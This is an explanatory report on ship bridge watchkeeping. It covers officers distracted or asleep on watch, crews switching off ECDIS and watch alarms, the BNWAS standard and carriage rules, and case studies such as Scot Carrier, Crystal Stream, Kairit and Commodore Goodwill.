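MAIB observed that Scot Carrier's second officer had little to do except keep a lookout and follow the ship's progress along a route already stored in the electronic chart. He used a tablet almost constantly for more than two hours, without once using the radar or the chart to get details of another ship. Adjusting the autopilot at the waypoints kept the ship on its route, so his neglect had no visible effect until the ship reached a waypoint with a barge beside it.

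This makes the habit hard to break. Most turns are safe even without a check for traffic, so an officer who never checks will usually get away with it. Whole crews can fall into similar habits. In 2017 the cargo ship Ruyter ran onto Rathlin Island, off Northern Ireland, after its master, who had been drinking, left the bridge unattended. MAIB found that the officers routinely kept the watch alarm off and posted no lookout at night. This had become normal because nothing had gone wrong before and nobody had objected.

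An officer may also pay less attention to a place he has passed many times without incident, particularly when he has no course change to make. Motin knew the Humber anchorage from earlier voyages, and Solong had been on one heading for more than eight hours. Baker held Motin's knowledge of the anchorage against him, saying he should have had it at the front of his mind. That is legally reasonable, but it doesn't rule out that familiarity made him less attentive.

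Officers with nothing to do on watch tend to find a distraction. On Priscilla, the ship that hit the rocks after two radio warnings, the officer had been watching videos on his phone and did not realise for about two hours that the ship was drifting off its route. The distraction can also be work. In 2004 the master of another ship in Scot Carrier's fleet was alone on the bridge and busy at the chart table when his ship hit a Danish fishing vessel. The watchkeeping code forbids other duties that interfere with navigation, but officers still have to do paperwork, and a quiet watch seems like a good time to do it.

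People absorbed in one thing can also fail to see another in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. UK guidance on mobile phones, quoted by MAIB, warns officers about it. It may explain why the second officer did not notice Karin Høj when he changed course at 0321, although the vessel was showing on both the radar and the electronic chart. For most of the two hours, the simpler explanation is enough: he was not looking. The bright tablet would also have spoiled his night vision, so he might not have seen the barge's stern light in a quick glance out of the window.

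### Alerts that officers switch off

Electronic equipment can do some of the watching. The chart system can sound an alarm if there is danger ahead, and the radar and transponder equipment can warn of a ship that will pass too close. Scot Carrier had all of these alarms, but its officers routinely disabled them because they went off so often that they were distracting. They did this although the master's standing orders prohibited switching off the chart alarms permanently.

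An alarm could have drawn the second officer's attention to Karin Høj at 0303, 24 minutes before the collision. The two ships were not yet on a collision course, so he might have dismissed it. Another alarm after he had settled on the new course would have left him about four minutes to avoid the collision. That was enough time, since Scot Carrier could alter course by 20 degrees in 20 seconds.

MAIB and DMAIB, its Danish counterpart, had already studied why officers do this. According to the Department for Transport's *MAIB and DMAIB Report* (2021), they had noticed in investigations of groundings since 2008 that officers were not using ECDIS, the certified electronic chart, as its designers intended. MAIB's *Collaborative study on the application and usability of ECDIS published* reports that they interviewed 155 users and observed voyages on 31 ships of various types in European waters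 between February and July 2018.

The users agreed that seeing the ship's position on the chart in real time made navigation much safer. Their most common complaint was about the alarms. In narrow waters, some went off whatever the settings because the ship really was close to hazards. Changing the settings also meant working through menus that many users did not fully understand. Some officers silenced or disabled the alarms, while others left them on but acknowledged them without finding out what they were for. Both responses reduce distraction, but they can also cause officers to miss a real warning.

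Switching off alarms is understandable in a buoyed channel with a pilot aboard, when several people are looking out of the windows. DMAIB and MAIB found it harder to understand in open water, where alarms annoy officers less often and a lone officer who is not watching the screen needs them most. One possible reason is that officers switch an alarm off near port and never switch it back on. Complicated menus, and company instructions that prescribe particular settings, discourage them from adjusting the system during a voyage.

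The study also cites a 2019 survey by Shipowners, a marine insurer, in which 45% of respondents agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating because so many sounded for no apparent reason. The figure was 60% among third officers, who are usually the most junior on the bridge, so the habit is not limited to older officers who grew up with paper charts.

Officers are supposed to check the satellite position by radar or bearings, but the equipment is so reliable that the check hardly ever finds an error, and some of those interviewed considered it counterproductive. Only officers who had experienced a faulty chart or a satellite failure fully understood why they had to do it. Trusting a system that is nearly always right is usually sensible, but on a lone watch the checks are also one of the few things that make the officer look at what is around the ship.

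The interviews are better evidence of why officers ignore alarms than of how many do. The chief inspectors said in their joint statement that "most operators disabled the alarms or ignored alerts", but the study was not designed to measure this in a representative sample. It also made no recommendations, as Nautilus International's *ECDIS shortcomings outlined in key MAIB and DMAIB report* points out. Three months after the study was published, Scot Carrier's second officer turned the ship towards Karin Høj with every relevant alarm disabled.

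### "Humans do not make good monitors"

In July 2025, four months after Solong hit the tanker, MAIB's chief inspector, Andrew Moll, called for a radical rethink of the role of human watchkeepers. He wrote in the branch's annual report that "humans do not make good monitors" and will find other things to do if they have too little stimulation (reported in Marine Industry News, *“Radical rethink needed” for role of human watchkeepers, says MAIB*). Citing the electronic chart study, he added that people can also be reluctant to use the functions that would alert them to a problem.

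These two claims are more worrying together. Better alarms would solve much of the problem of poor monitoring if people used them well, and people who disliked alarms could do without them if they watched carefully. Scot Carrier's second officer was neither watching nor using the alarms.

Moll did not say what the new role should be. Nautilus Federation's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* (2025) says that MAIB intended to look into the problem further in future investigations. In *MAIB Annual Report*, a discussion on a mariners' forum, one contributor asked whether Moll wanted stronger coffee and electric shock collars, or thought AI could do the job better.

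The accidents that prompted the statement do not all support it equally well. MAIB's *Collision between the bulk carrier Polesie and the general cargo ship Verity* covers one of them, which sank Verity and killed five people. Its safety issues include the need for a proper lookout, but also the need to take clear action in good time and the timing of advice from the shore. A more stimulating job might not help an officer who is watching the other ship but acts too late.

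### A careless officer or a badly designed job?

Baker, the judge in Motin's case, told him that he had been "a serious accident waiting to happen". Judge Peter Henry used almost the same phrase about how a company ran its ships. When he sentenced Farrow and Intrada, he called the Scot Carrier collision "an accident waiting to happen" and said that the biggest failure was not providing lookouts.

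Baker's explanation accounts for the switched-off watch alarm, since a dull watch does not force a master to switch it off and Motin knew that he was breaking the rules. But it does not explain why someone with 40 years at sea and apparently no earlier significant accident stopped looking out that morning. A criminal court has to decide whether the defendant was at fault and how seriously, and Baker could do that without knowing what had distracted Motin.

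MAIB's explanation accounts for how often the same failures occur on different ships, among officers with quite different characters. But most officers with the same dull job do not spend well over an hour on a video chat site in a traffic lane. The job makes such lapses more likely but does not determine who will have one. On Scot Carrier, alcohol probably also contributed.

The explanations also overlap, because a job like this can make people complacent. Someone who commands the same ship for 15 years, with equipment that nearly always works, sees plenty of evidence that he can safely leave an alarm off. Motin's replacement could therefore become complacent too, though Motin was still responsible for following the rules even when they seemed pointless.

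The history of Scot Carrier's fleet of about 13 ships is the nearest thing to a test. Between 2004 and 2008, three of its ships, each with one person on the bridge, hit a buoy, a fishing vessel and a bulk carrier. Intrada responded with new procedures, training and, where practical, an extra officer. By 2021, Scot Carrier and other ships in the fleet were again sailing at night without lookouts. After Scot Carrier collided with Karin Høj, Intrada sent its masters a reminder, tested crews for alcohol more often and had a consultant audit their navigation. Another of its ships, Scot Explorer, later collided with a gas carrier, and the chief inspector wrote to the company about the standard of watchkeeping aboard, according to MAIB's *Collision between general cargo vessel Scot Explorer and gas carrier Happy Falcon*.

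Different people were on watch over those two decades, so one careless officer cannot be the whole explanation. The fault could still lie more with this company than with the job. Finding out would require comparing the company's record with those of similar fleets on similar routes, and MAIB has not published such a comparison.

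## Do bridge watch alarms work?

The watch alarm was off on Danio, BBC Marmara and NCL Salten, so those groundings don't show how well it works when it is on. In theory, it should sound soon enough to wake a sleeping officer in most open-water cases, but many crews switch it off, and on dozens of Japanese ships it did not sound while the officer slept. Nobody seems to have measured how many accidents it prevents.

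### The sequence of alarms

The basic design dates from IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002). While the system is on, a timer runs silently for a set period of 3 to 12 minutes. If nobody resets it in time, a light flashes on the bridge. Fifteen seconds later an alarm sounds on the bridge, and after another 15 seconds one sounds in the quarters of the master or a backup officer. Ninety seconds after that, an alarm sounds where other crew members who could help are likely to be.

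On larger ships, the installer may lengthen the gap between the last two alarms to three minutes, to give the master or backup officer time to reach the bridge. On cargo ships, these two alarms may instead sound together.

Adding up the longest delay at every step gives the third column of this table. The last two columns convert it into nautical miles:

| Stage | Shortest time since last reset | Longest time since last reset | Longest, at 8 knots | Longest, at 16 knots |
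|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light flashes on the bridge | 3 min | 12 min | 1.6 miles | 3.2 miles |
| Alarm sounds on the bridge | 3 min 15 s | 12 min 15 s | 1.6 miles | 3.3 miles |
| Alarm reaches the master or backup officer | 3 min 30 s | 12 min 30 s | 1.7 miles | 3.3 miles |
| Separate alarm reaches other crew | 5 min | 15 min 30 s | 2.1 miles | 4.1 miles |

With the silent period set to three minutes, a ship travels just under a mile at 16 knots, or about half a mile at 8 knots, before the alarm reaches the master.

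The delay is often shorter than this because the timer starts at the last reset, not when the officer falls asleep. If an officer presses a button each time the light flashes, every 12 minutes, and nods off at a random moment, six minutes of the silent period will be left on average.

In narrow waters, the alarm can be too slow even at its shortest setting. Fiordland Navigator hit the side of the fiord about three minutes after its master fell asleep, and at that setting the alarm's light would only just have started to flash.

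The alarms also differ in loudness. The bridge alarm has a tone "intended to alert, but not to startle", which suits an officer busy at the chart table. Only the alarms elsewhere on the ship have to be loud enough to wake sleeping people. If the officer of the watch is deeply asleep, the design therefore relies on somebody else waking up and coming to the bridge.

Some units also have an emergency button that immediately sounds the alarm in the master's or backup officer's quarters. A lone watchkeeper can use it to call for help without leaving the controls.

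### What a reset proves

A single action by the officer resets the system, which cancels the light and any sounding alarms and restarts the silent period. Every reset point must be in a part of the bridge with a proper view outside, so the master cannot silence the alarm from their cabin. Holding a reset button down has no effect on the timer, so wedging it down does not disable the system.

There are three common ways to reset the alarm. Apart from buttons, a ship may have motion sensors, or a link to equipment such as the radar and the electronic chart, so that using the equipment counts as a reset. Each proves something slightly different:

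| Reset by | What it proves | How it can happen when nobody is attending |
|---|---|---|
| Button | Somebody pressed it | The officer presses it out of habit while doing something else |
| Motion sensor | Something moved | The officer shifts in his sleep, or a curtain moves |
| Radar or electronic chart | Somebody used the equipment | The officer uses it for something other than keeping watch |

Resetting the alarm doesn't prove that anyone has looked out of the window. IMO describes the alarm as monitoring the officer's "awareness", and expects resets from other equipment to register mental alertness as well as physical activity. But the alarm can only detect a long period without any activity. That is a good sign that the officer is asleep, ill or absent, but the alarm misses an officer who is awake and distracted. Scot Carrier's second officer zoomed out on the electronic chart to show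 a stranger where he was, which would have reset an alarm linked to the chart.

The alarm can be set to on, off or automatic. In automatic mode it runs only while an autopilot or track control is steering. Only the master is supposed to be able to change the setting or the length of the silent period, so the panel has a key or a password.

### Which ships have to carry one

The 2002 standard specified how watch alarms should be built but did not require ships to carry them. Denmark made alarms compulsory after the cargo ship Karen Danielsen hit the Great Belt bridge in 2005, and it proposed the system to IMO, according to gCaptain's *Shen Neng 1 oil spill*. In June 2009 IMO amended SOLAS, the international convention on safety of life at sea, and the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Navigation Safety* includes the text of the amendment.

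New passenger ships of any size, and new cargo ships of 150 gross tonnage or more, had to have an alarm if construction dated from July 2011 or later. Existing ships got more time. The 2009 deadlines covered those built since July 2002, and a second amendment in 2013, printed in IMO's *SOLAS Consolidated Edition 2014 Supplement* (2014), dealt with older ones. Each ship had until its first survey after the date shown:

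| Type of ship | Built July 2002 to June 2011 | Built before July 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger ships of any size | 1 July 2012 | 1 January 2016 |
| Cargo ships, 3,000 gross tonnage or more | 1 July 2012 | 1 January 2016 |
| Cargo ships, 500 to under 3,000 | 1 July 2013 | 1 January 2017 |
| Cargo ships, 150 to under 500 | 1 July 2014 | 1 January 2018 |

The smallest and oldest ships did not need an alarm until more than 15 years after IMO agreed on a standard for them. Flag states could exempt an older ship if it was due to leave service within two years after its deadline for fitting one. They could also accept an alarm installed before July 2011 that did not fully meet the standard.

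The 2002 standard recommended running the alarm whenever the autopilot was steering, "unless inhibited by the Master". The amendments to SOLAS require it to be on whenever the ship is under way at sea, with no exception for the master's judgement. The off setting remained, however. The IEC, the international body for electrical standards, still incorporates the 2002 requirements in its 2026 draft of the detailed technical standard, *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems*.

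Many small vessels are exempt from carrying a bridge watch alarm. SOLAS lets each flag state decide how far its equipment rules apply to fishing vessels, ships under 150 gross tonnage, and ships under 500 gross tonnage on domestic voyages. The UK does not require an alarm on any of these, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 610 (M+F) Amendment 1 navigation* (2025). Japan extended the requirement to domestic coastal ships under 500 tons. In the United States, existing towing vessels longer than 65 feet got at least five years from their first certificate of inspection to comply, according to Professional Mariner's *Rise of BNWAS adds to concerns over alarm fatigue*.

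### Nora Victoria and Crystal Stream

The Norwegian workboat Nora Victoria had no watch alarm and was not required to have one. On the evening of 30 June 2014, the skipper left the quay at Knarholmen. About 15 minutes later he switched on the autopilot, set a course for a beacon on the island of Finnøy and sat down. He fell asleep before he was due to turn, and the boat ran aground at 2233.

The grounding felt to him like fairly gentle braking. He quickly checked for damage, backed off and carried on, and only then discovered that the boat was taking on water. He tried to run it aground again but failed. He left the boat at about 2245, and it sank within two minutes.

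The Accident Investigation Board Norway found that the watchkeeper on the *Nora Victoria* had built up a considerable sleep deficit over the previous few days. In its *Report on marine accident with Nora Victoria* (2015), the board recommended that Norway require some protection against sleepy skippers on cargo ships under 150 gross tonnage too.

An alarm built to IMO's standard might not suit such a boat. The skipper seems to have been alone aboard, with nobody else for the later alarms to wake. That leaves only the bridge alarm, which the standard does not require to be loud enough to wake a sleeper. A rule for boats like this would need to require a louder bridge alarm.

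The prawn trawler Crystal Stream, lost in Loch Fyne in June 2025, had a watch alarm, but it was not operating. The alarm was not linked to the autopilot, so engaging the autopilot did not start it. MAIB's *Grounding and subsequent loss of the fishing vessel Crystal Stream* (2026) reports that the skipper had rested for a little over four hours in the 24 hours before the accident. The boat left Tarbert at about 0330 for its fourth day of fishing that week. The skipper slept for about an hour on the way out, then spent most of the day in the wheelhouse with the windows open, drinking coffee frequently.

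The skipper or a deckhand could have prevented the accident without any alarm. At about 2200 the deckhand offered to take the watch, but the skipper declined. At about 2345 the same deckhand, who was sorting the catch on deck, saw that the boat was going past Tarbert, but assumed that the skipper had decided to fish for longer and went on working. At about 0006 the boat hit an underwater obstruction.

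If the skipper was already asleep when the boat passed Tarbert, it was then about 21 minutes from the obstruction. An alarm set to the longest period allowed on merchant ships would have sounded in the wheelhouse by about 2357, when the boat, travelling at seven knots, was still a mile away. MAIB's *Safety flyer to the fishing industry* (2026) says only that a working alarm "stood a good chance" of waking the skipper, who could then have found somebody else to take over.

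That second step matters because an alarm does not reduce fatigue. BBC Marmara's second officer woke to an alarm on the electronic chart, changed course, and was snoring about half an hour later. An officer who presses the button and sits down again relies on the alarm to wake him every time.

UK guidance strongly recommends a watch alarm with any autopilot on a fishing vessel, but does not require one. Crystal Stream's owner has since installed alarms on its other boats.

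### Why crews switch the alarm off

*The use of mandatory equipment on board cargo ships* (Sampson, Acejo and colleagues, 2016) gives the fullest account of what officers think of watch alarms. Between 2012 and 2016 the Cardiff University team spent 244 days on cargo ships, interviewed seafarers at sea and ashore, and surveyed 2,500 officers in five countries. Most of the seafarers they talked to thought the alarm was useful, but 42% of those surveyed said they had switched one off with the captain's permission, and another 5% without it. Seventy per cent could understand why people did so.

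The survey's sample was not random, because the researchers recruited officers at training centres and seafarers' welfare centres. They also asked whether officers had ever switched an alarm off, so the 42% includes people who did it only once. But the survey suggests that the master usually makes the decision to switch off the alarm, or at least approves it.

The main complaint about the alarm was having to reset it. If the alarm is reset by a button, an officer has to press it about 30 times in a six-hour watch on the longest silent period, and 120 times on the shortest. Over an 84-hour week of six hours on and six off, that makes 420 or 1,680 resets, nearly all of them by an officer who is already awake.

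Motion sensors did not always help. One officer told the researchers that he had to correct about 200 charts a week in a part of the bridge the sensors did not cover, so he had to stop every three minutes to press a button. On the same ship, the chief mate once stepped outside long enough to set off the alarm in the captain's cabin, which woke the officer on the deck below.

Some officers saw no point in using an alarm at night when a lookout was with them. That is reasonable if the lookout is on the bridge and stays there. But on several of the ships that ran aground, the logbook recorded a lookout when there was none, and Jambo's lookout had gone below.

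Others thought the alarm was for people the master did not yet trust. On one ship, the master switched it on when he and the chief officer had just joined, and switched it off a few days later when everyone was familiar with the bridge. The risk of someone falling asleep had hardly changed, because knowing the equipment does not keep a watchkeeper awake in the early morning.

Masters may also switch off the alarm for their own watches, since the key only prevents junior officers from doing so. Solong's master told the court in January 2026 that he sometimes had the alarm on when he was alone and sometimes did not. He had switched it off because "I trusted myself" (Pletschke, 2026, *Waking up to the BNWAS*). Pletschke, herself a master, asks how many ships run the alarm for junior officers but switch it off when the master is on watch.

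The watch alarm is also only one of many alarms that a ship's crew has to deal with. In Shipowners' Club's *Investigating the effects of bridge alarms*, 89% of respondents said that false alarms were a problem, and many commented that different systems made the same sound. Of the respondents, 24% (56 people) never or seldom used the watch alarm. That figure may not hold for officers in general, because the insurer recruited respondents through trade media in 2017 and 2018 and most were masters. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026) reports that the classification society Lloyd's Register collected more than 40 million alarm-related events from 11 ships and found that many ships produced thousands of alarms a day, most of them of little use to the crew.

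In its 2023 review, which found a missing lookout or a disabled alarm in 20 of 81 investigations, MAIB identified four things about watch alarms that these cases had in common:

- crews saw the alarm as an unnecessary nuisance and not as an important safeguard;
- ships went on using separate, retrofitted units that somebody had to reset by hand;
- the key or code stayed on the bridge, so anyone on watch could disable the alarm;
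- the ship's voyage data recorder did not store whether the alarm was on.

The first two are connected. An owner adding an alarm to an existing ship could meet the requirement with a stand-alone unit and a few buttons, the kind most likely to annoy the crew. The last two explain why a crew could keep the alarm off for months. Anyone could switch it off, and an auditor or inspector who came aboard in port had no way to tell that it had been off.

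This has not improved much since. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Bridge navigational safety and risk of collision* (2025) still lists the muting or misuse of watch alarms and other equipment among the causes of recent accidents.

### Switched on but silent

Switching the alarm on is not always enough. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *For Prevention of Accidents Caused by Dozing Watchkeepers on Cargo ships* (2023) covers 45 accidents on cargo ships and tankers in which the person on watch had dozed off, drawn from reports the board published between 2018 and 2022. The watchkeeper was alone on 43 of the ships, and the same number were on autopilot. Most of the ships were small, between 200 and 500 tons.

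Forty of them had a watch alarm, and on 34 it was on. On 33 of those 34 it never sounded. The board gave these reasons, many of them only as probable:

| Why the alarm stayed silent | Ships |
|---|---|
| The sensor took the sleeper's movements for normal activity | 16 |
| The accident happened before the silent period ran out | 9 |
| One or the other of these | 3 |
| Something covered the sensor | 2 |
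| Faulty wiring | 2 |
| Unknown | 1 |

One of the sensor failures ended in a collision at around ten on a March morning. The master of a 498-ton cargo ship was alone on watch in good visibility, with few other ships about. He was tired after a long time aboard because the company had been unable to find a replacement. He fell asleep in his chair, and his ship hit a much larger ship drifting ahead. The alarm's maker recommended aiming the sensor so that the watchkeeper had to raise a hand to reset it. On this ship it pointed lower and picked up the movements of his body and legs as he slept.

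The board thought the master had probably been less alert because he believed the alarm would sound if he dozed off. If so, the alarm did some harm as well as failing to help. An officer who trusts the alarm may sit down when he would otherwise have stood.

In another case the alarm was too slow. The master of a 299-ton tanker felt sleepy at about ten at night, while leaning with both elbows on the steering gear, but thought he would stay awake because he had to change course soon. He fell asleep, missed the turn and hit a reef less than seven minutes later. The alarm's silent period was seven minutes, and the crew afterwards shortened it to three. More than half of the 45 accidents happened in or around the Seto Inland Sea, where islands and narrow channels leave little time for any alarm to work.

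The board studied only accidents, and an alarm that wakes the officer in time usually prevents one, so its figures don't show that watch alarms fail 33 times out of 34. If 1,000 officers had fallen asleep with the alarm on and it had woken 966 of them in time, the other 34 would have had accidents, nearly all with a silent alarm. The board would have seen the same 34 accidents if only 40 officers had fallen asleep and the alarm had woken six in time.

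The figures are much better evidence of how alarms fail. Motion sensors that could not tell a sleeping person from a waking one account for about half of the failures, perhaps more. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency also warns that objects such as a revolving fan or ribbons tied to an air-conditioning outlet can reset the alarms, and tells ships' staff to check for them regularly.

### Which alarm would crews leave on?

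MAIB contrasts alarms that the officer resets by hand with those that movement sensors or bridge equipment reset automatically. A motion sensor spares the officer most of the button-pressing, so the crew has less reason to switch the alarm off. However, the Japanese accidents show that a sleeping officer's fidgeting may also reset it. Officers are very unlikely to press a button in their sleep, though having to press it is a nuisance when they are awake.

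Linking the alarm to the radar, chart and other equipment looks like the best compromise. An officer who is adjusting the radar is awake, and normal use of the equipment would reset the alarm without extra effort. The bridge would also need a button, because an attentive officer might go 12 minutes on a quiet night without touching anything. Sampson and colleagues recommended linked systems for all new ships. Among the officers they surveyed, 42% preferred linked systems, 28% preferred buttons and 26% preferred motion sensors.

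A linked system would also make a shorter silent period easier to accept. The Japan Transport Safety Board advises setting the period as short as possible, which would have helped on the tanker. With buttons alone, a three-minute setting interrupts the watchkeeper four times as often as a 12-minute one, and a crew that finds this unbearable may end up with no alarm.

Keeping the key off the bridge does not help if nobody has switched the alarm on, as on NCL Salten. Automatic mode would prevent such forgetfulness because the alarm starts when the autopilot does. It does not fully satisfy SOLAS, which also requires the alarm to be on when somebody is steering by hand under way, but it would cover the time on autopilot, when a sleeping officer is most dangerous. A master who wants the alarm off could still choose the off setting as easily as before.

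Recording the alarm's use also provides a check on the master. Under UK guidance, voyage data recorders installed since December 2009 have to store each stage of the watch alarm, although ships could wait until the recorder's annual test to connect it. These records are useful after an accident but not quite enough for an audit. If the recorder shows no alarms for a week, the officers may have reset the system promptly every time, or somebody may have switched it off. The recorder would have to store the alarm's setting as well, so that an auditor in port could check a month of night watches without relying on the crew's written records.

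### How many accidents has it prevented?

A search found no studies comparing accident rates before and after ships had to carry watch alarms. In early 2026, 15 years after the requirement began, Pletschke was still asking how effective the alarm had been. She wrote that it had undoubtedly woken many officers who had fallen asleep on watch, and a seafarer in the Cardiff study said it had saved a lot of ships. They are very likely right, but neither gave figures.

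Accidents prevented by bridge watch alarms are hard to count because crews seldom report near misses. Investigators mainly see cases in which the alarm was off, broken or too slow.

The remaining evidence is investigators' judgements about single accidents, such as MAIB's view that an alarm would probably have woken Danio's chief officer. These judgements are convincing about timing, but they concern ships on which the alarm was off. They also assume that the alarm would have worked as designed, which the Japanese accidents make less certain.

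The staggered deadlines would allow a better test. A 2,000-ton cargo ship built in 2003 had to have an alarm by its first survey after July 2013, while a similar ship built in 2001 had another three and a half years. The gap between newer and older ships is the same in every size class. If alarms work as crews use them, groundings in the small hours should have fallen first among the newer ships and later among the older ones. Midday groundings, which seldom involve a sleeping officer, should have changed less.

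Such a study could easily miss a real effect. Some owners had fitted alarms long before they had to, as Jambo's manager did on most of its ships. Fatigue groundings are also few, and investigators miss some of them. A ship with its alarm switched off would still count as having an alarm. If fatigue groundings fell only slightly or not at all, that might mean that the alarm does not wake people, or that crews do not use it.

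Recorder data could distinguish between these two explanations. A company could use data from ordinary voyages to count how often the alarm reached the master's cabin, at what time of night, and how far the ship was from land or its next turn. Some of those alarms would be false, because the officer had gone to the toilet or was working outside the sensor's range. The rest would be the closest available record of accidents avoided.

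## Does a second person on watch prevent accidents?

In the 1990s, IMO let some ships test whether one officer could safely keep a night watch alone. It dropped these trials under pressure from several member states, then revived them the following year, according to MarineLink's *"Watch" On The One-Man Bridge Continues*. The trials were to run until the end of 1997, after which governments would review the results and reconsider whether STCW should permit lone watches at night.

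Governments never changed the rule, which still allows a lone watch only in daylight. A search found no published results from the trials, so it is unclear how much they influenced the decision to keep the rule. The search also found no record of which states had proposed the trials or what conditions the ships had to meet.

Even counting accidents could hardly have shown whether a second person on watch prevents them. If 100 ships each kept one lone night watch a day for two years, they would keep 73,000 watches. If one such watch in 100,000 ended in a grounding, there would be 0.7 groundings on average, and about an even chance of none. A trial of that size could not show the benefit of a lookout, even if having one halved the risk.

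In April 1998, a few months after the trials were due to end, the UK sent IMO a paper on accidents in which the officer of the watch had fallen asleep. The UK was certain that the lack of a lookout had contributed. But it also urged owners to consider watch alarms "irrespective of the watch structure", and asked IMO to develop the standard that appeared in 2002. Around the same time, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency warned that owners and masters who left the officer as the only lookout in darkness ran a serious risk of prosecution.

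### Bruce Stone

MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the collision between Bruce Stone and Loverval* (2001), which has a short section on one-man bridge operation at night, quotes the UK paper. Bruce Stone was a 44-metre tank barge that carried gas oil up the Thames with a master, a mate and an engineer. In the early hours of 21 December 2000 it was returning down the river empty. The mate stood lookout at the bow until the barge had cleared the London bridges. He then took over the wheelhouse, and the other two went to bed.

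The mate had been awake since 0545 the previous morning, after a night of broken sleep. He had shared a bottle of wine at lunch and drunk two pints of beer in the evening, and he was sitting in a heated wheelhouse. At 0138 he noted passing Crayfordness. The next thing he remembered was waking with a ship dead ahead and the shore station calling him on the radio. He put the engine full astern, but the barge hit the cargo ship Loverval, which was moored at Purfleet, and holed it above the waterline.

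The report gives the time of the collision as 0146 in one place and 0150 in another, so the mate slept for 12 minutes at most. Bruce Stone had no watch alarm, and an alarm set to the longest interval allowed on seagoing ships would probably have sounded too late. Anyone looking out of the window would only have needed to see that the barge was heading for a moored ship. MAIB thought a second man could have kept the mate awake or, failing that, noticed the danger in time.

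The international watchkeeping code did not apply to a river barge, so leaving the mate alone did not break it. The crew did use a lookout between the bridges, where they thought they needed one. But with three people aboard, the lookout was the man who had to take the next watch, so he lost rest.

### What happens after the lookout leaves

Besides seeing things that the officer has missed, a lookout can wake the officer, fetch the master or take the wheel. Simply being there may also help, since French officers rated conversation as the most effective way to stay awake on watch. Nobody seems to have tested this at sea, but three of the accidents and near misses offer a rough comparison, because the officer had company for part of the night and then lost it:

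| Ship | Lookout left the bridge | Officer fell asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Jambo | About 0355 | Between 0405 and 0415 |
| Kairit | About 0540 | Shortly afterwards |
| NCL Salten | 0420, by a forum contributor's account | Some time before 0506 |

Jambo's chief officer stayed awake for nearly two hours with a seaman on the bridge, then fell asleep 10 to 20 minutes after the seaman left. Kairit's chief officer stayed awake from midnight until the seaman left. Both men grew more tired as the night went on, which could partly explain this, and a tired officer may be more willing to let the lookout go. Accident reports also don't cover nights when the lookout left and the officer stayed awake. Even so, the timing is striking, particularly on Jambo.

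The Japanese figures also suggest that a second person helps prevent accidents. In 43 of the 45 accidents in which the person on watch dozed off, that person was alone. But this is strong evidence only if most of Japan's small cargo ships kept two people on the bridge, and they may well not have.

### How Kairit missed the shore

The Marine Safety Investigation Unit's *MV Kairit* (2025) describes how the ship's chief officer fell asleep on watch for about an hour. Kairit entered a traffic separation scheme between Sweden and Denmark at 0505 and was due to turn from 291 to 336 degrees about 45 minutes later. At around 0540, the chief officer sent the seaman to make a safety round and measure any water in the bottom of the cargo hold, which was routine when the ship was loaded. The chief officer was sitting in the bridge chair because he had begun to feel tired after 0500, and he fell asleep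 before the turn.

By 0615 the Swedish vessel traffic service had called the ship several times without an answer, and it alerted the Danish Maritime Assistance Service. The Danish service tried voice radio and digital alerts, then telephoned the company, which rang the ship. The chief officer slept through at least 35 minutes of calls and alerts, and was still asleep when the master came up to take over the watch shortly before 0650. The master answered the Swedish operator, who told him to alter course at once, and he turned the ship to starboard.

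A second person prevented this grounding, but only because the watch was nearly over. The investigators thought the chief officer was probably in deep sleep, from which people are hard to rouse. The calls rang only on the bridge, and nobody else was there to hear them. If the chief officer fell asleep within a few minutes of the seaman leaving, a working watch alarm would have sounded in the master's cabin well before six o'clock.

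The seaman had apparently not returned after 70 minutes. The Marine Safety Investigation Unit was reluctant to call his absence complacency, because the officer needed somebody to make the round and had nobody else to send. It thought the crew might also have stopped seeing the lookout as important.

Earlier that morning, having a lookout on the bridge had not prevented a missed turn. The Swedish station reported that it had called Kairit once, when the ship failed to turn on entering the scheme. The chief officer answered and altered course, but sounded tired. A seaman was still on the bridge then. He may have been watching for other ships, as he was supposed to, without knowing where the next turn was. A lookout who has not seen the plan can spot a lighthouse or a fishing boat, but can't tell by looking at open water that the ship has missed a turn.

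### Seeing the danger but not reporting it

In 2024 the tanker Hafnia Nile collided with another tanker, Ceres I. The officer of the watch was reportedly doing paperwork behind a curtain, which would have left only the lookout watching the sea. According to The Maritime Executive's *Singapore Charges Two from Hafnia Nile with Causing Fatal Tanker Collision*, prosecutors alleged that the lookout saw the ship "approaching close" to Ceres I and failed to alert the officer, and that he steered the ship without an order.

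If these allegations are true, he noticed the danger and tried to do something about it, but never told the person in charge. The charges do not explain why he would have kept quiet. The officer also faced charges, for failing to appraise the situation and to ensure that the ship kept a proper watch.

The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Commodore Goodwill v L'Ecume II* (2026) reconstructs a similar silence almost minute by minute. On 8 December 2022 the 119-metre freight ferry Commodore Goodwill was crossing from Guernsey to Jersey when it hit and sank the fishing boat L'Ecume II, killing all three people aboard the boat. Publication had to wait for a criminal trial, so the report did not appear until June 2026.

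The ferry had 23 crew and a lookout on duty, but the officer sent him to breakfast at 0504, nearly three hours before sunrise. This regular arrangement freed the lookout to help on the car deck in port. He returned at 0522 and, through binoculars, saw the lights of L'Ecume II, which the officer had pointed out on the radar.

About nine minutes before the collision, the lookout selected the fishing boat on the second radar, which predicted that the two vessels would pass at a distance of zero. He tried to tell the officer, but the officer was on the telephone to the engine room and the lookout decided not to interrupt. When the call ended, the officer told him to prepare the manoeuvring controls on the bridge wing, the open platform at the side of the bridge. He went without passing on what he had seen. To take the covers off the controls he had to face aft, so he could no longer see L'Ecume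 II.

The officer was watching the boat by eye while he worked through an arrival checklist. He had altered course by seven degrees and thought that was enough. At 0533 he made another small change. L'Ecume II then turned the wrong way, towards the ferry's new course. The lookout came back 13 seconds before the collision and exclaimed that the fishing boat was doing nothing to avoid them.

The lookout could understand the radar, since he was also qualified as an officer of the watch. But he had been aboard for six weeks, and the officer for two years. The officer was comfortable passing about 0.2 miles from other vessels, although the master's standing orders required at least a nautical mile. The master told investigators that officers rarely called him about close passes. A lookout who had watched several close passes without anyone commenting might reasonably have assumed that this was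 another.

The officer could also have put the lookout at the wheel. When the officer ordered a large turn, the autopilot was still steering, and its settings limited the rudder to five degrees. The lookout was out on the wing, so nobody was free to steer by hand and turn harder.

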